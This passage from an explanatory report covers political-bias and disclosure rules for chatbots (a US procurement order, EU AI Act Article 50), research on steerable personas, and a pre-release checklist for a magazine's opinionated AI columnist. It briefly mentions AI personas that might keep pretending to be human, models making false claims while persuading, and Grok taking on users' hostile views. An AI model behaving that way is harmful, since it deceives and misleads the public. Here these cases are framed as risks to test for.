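American federal policy on political bias applies to the models the government buys and does not stop a private magazine from publishing an opinionated chatbot. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Under the order, an official may therefore ask a model to argue like a socialist, but a developer may not secretly instruct it to favor socialism. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government moved in December 2025 to require vendors to measure political bias if they want to sell to it.

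The European Union's AI Act regulates disclosure rather than the opinions a chatbot expresses. Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. If an editor revises the anti-lawn columnist's articles before publication, the magazine may not need to label them, but the live chatbot must still be recognizable as an AI.

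As passed in 2024, the act applied these duties from August 2, 2026. The European Commission later proposed giving developers more time to start marking the output of systems already on the market, so developers of older systems should check which date applies.

Even when the law requires disclosure, deciding what to disclose is difficult. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to correct it truthfully. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%, even though the information was accurate, and people who read it wrote more and argued more. A label that identifies an AI and describes its role is easier to defend than a general warning about bias, which anyone can use to discredit a model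 they dislike.

### Should models be able to speak for everyone?

Supporters of steerable models argue that a single default persona cannot serve a public that disagrees about values. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) blame the single-voice chatbot for making people think less for themselves, narrowing their political beliefs and eroding cultural differences. They propose showing several personas side by side, so that the user has to compare their answers. A user who asks about lawns might see replies from an ecologist, a groundskeeper and a father of three.

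Their case rests on a review of existing research, and they acknowledge that researchers rarely test such designs on users. Some of the evidence they cite shows that users prefer and trust models that agree with them, so if people could choose, many would probably pick the persona that shares their opinions and never hear from the others. Showing the personas together avoids this, provided that the model plays each of them well. As earlier sections explained, models are worse at unfamiliar combinations of views, and a panel on which the minority speaker is the least convincing could harm that minority more than leaving it out would.

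The argument against steerability is that propagandists can use it too, since a model that can speak for any group can also produce unlimited text impersonating that group. Bućan and colleagues add that a system can build a persona automatically from a user's earlier conversations. Each user might then get a slightly different slant, and no outsider would see the whole pattern.

Both sides are right about the capability, so the argument is about where to put the limits. Restricting what a model can portray would burden novelists, teachers and people with unpopular opinions. It would do less to hinder an influence operation, which can use an open-weight model and, judging by the experiment with GPT-4, may gain little from the persona. Limits on concealment and automated mass messaging target the harm more directly. OpenAI's campaigning rules mostly work this way, since they allow a persuasive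 speech that a person delivers but forbid an automated chatbot that makes the same case. But these limits bind only people who use a provider's service or obey the law.

Bućan and colleagues suggest that authorized instructions should change a model's answers predictably, symmetrically and visibly, a standard that both sides could accept. A model that will argue for strict immigration controls but not for open borders does not meet the symmetry requirement, whatever its default opinions are.

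### Checks before release

The gardening magazine could check its columnist as follows before readers meet it:

1. Put a plain label on the chat window, for example "An AI character with strong opinions about lawns". Then ask the columnist, in earnest and late in a long conversation, whether it is human. It should give up the act for that answer.
2. Write down which claims are opinions and which are facts, and have someone who knows about soil and water check the facts in a sample of a hundred answers. If there is also a pro-lawn columnist, check both. Vargiu and Nai report that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even with instructions to be truthful.
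3. Ask about subjects that the persona's description leaves out, such as immigration or vaccines. An anti-lawn columnist has no need of views on either, and the developer can instruct it to decline.
4. Feed it hostile and extreme letters from readers and see whether it adopts their tone or their opinions. Grok failed in this way.
5. Reverse the persona and compare. Bućan and colleagues recommend reporting how far a model moves, whether it moves equally in opposite directions, whether stronger wording stops having an effect, and how often it refuses.
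6. Let people whom the persona describes or attacks read some of its answers. Homeowners who like their lawns will notice unfair descriptions of themselves that the magazine's staff may miss.
7. Read the provider's current rules, or the license, with the actual audience in mind, and look up whether any election or ballot measure touches the subject.
8. Name one person who approves every change to the system prompt, keeps the old versions and can switch the columnist off. The same person should repeat the tests whenever the prompt or the underlying model changes.
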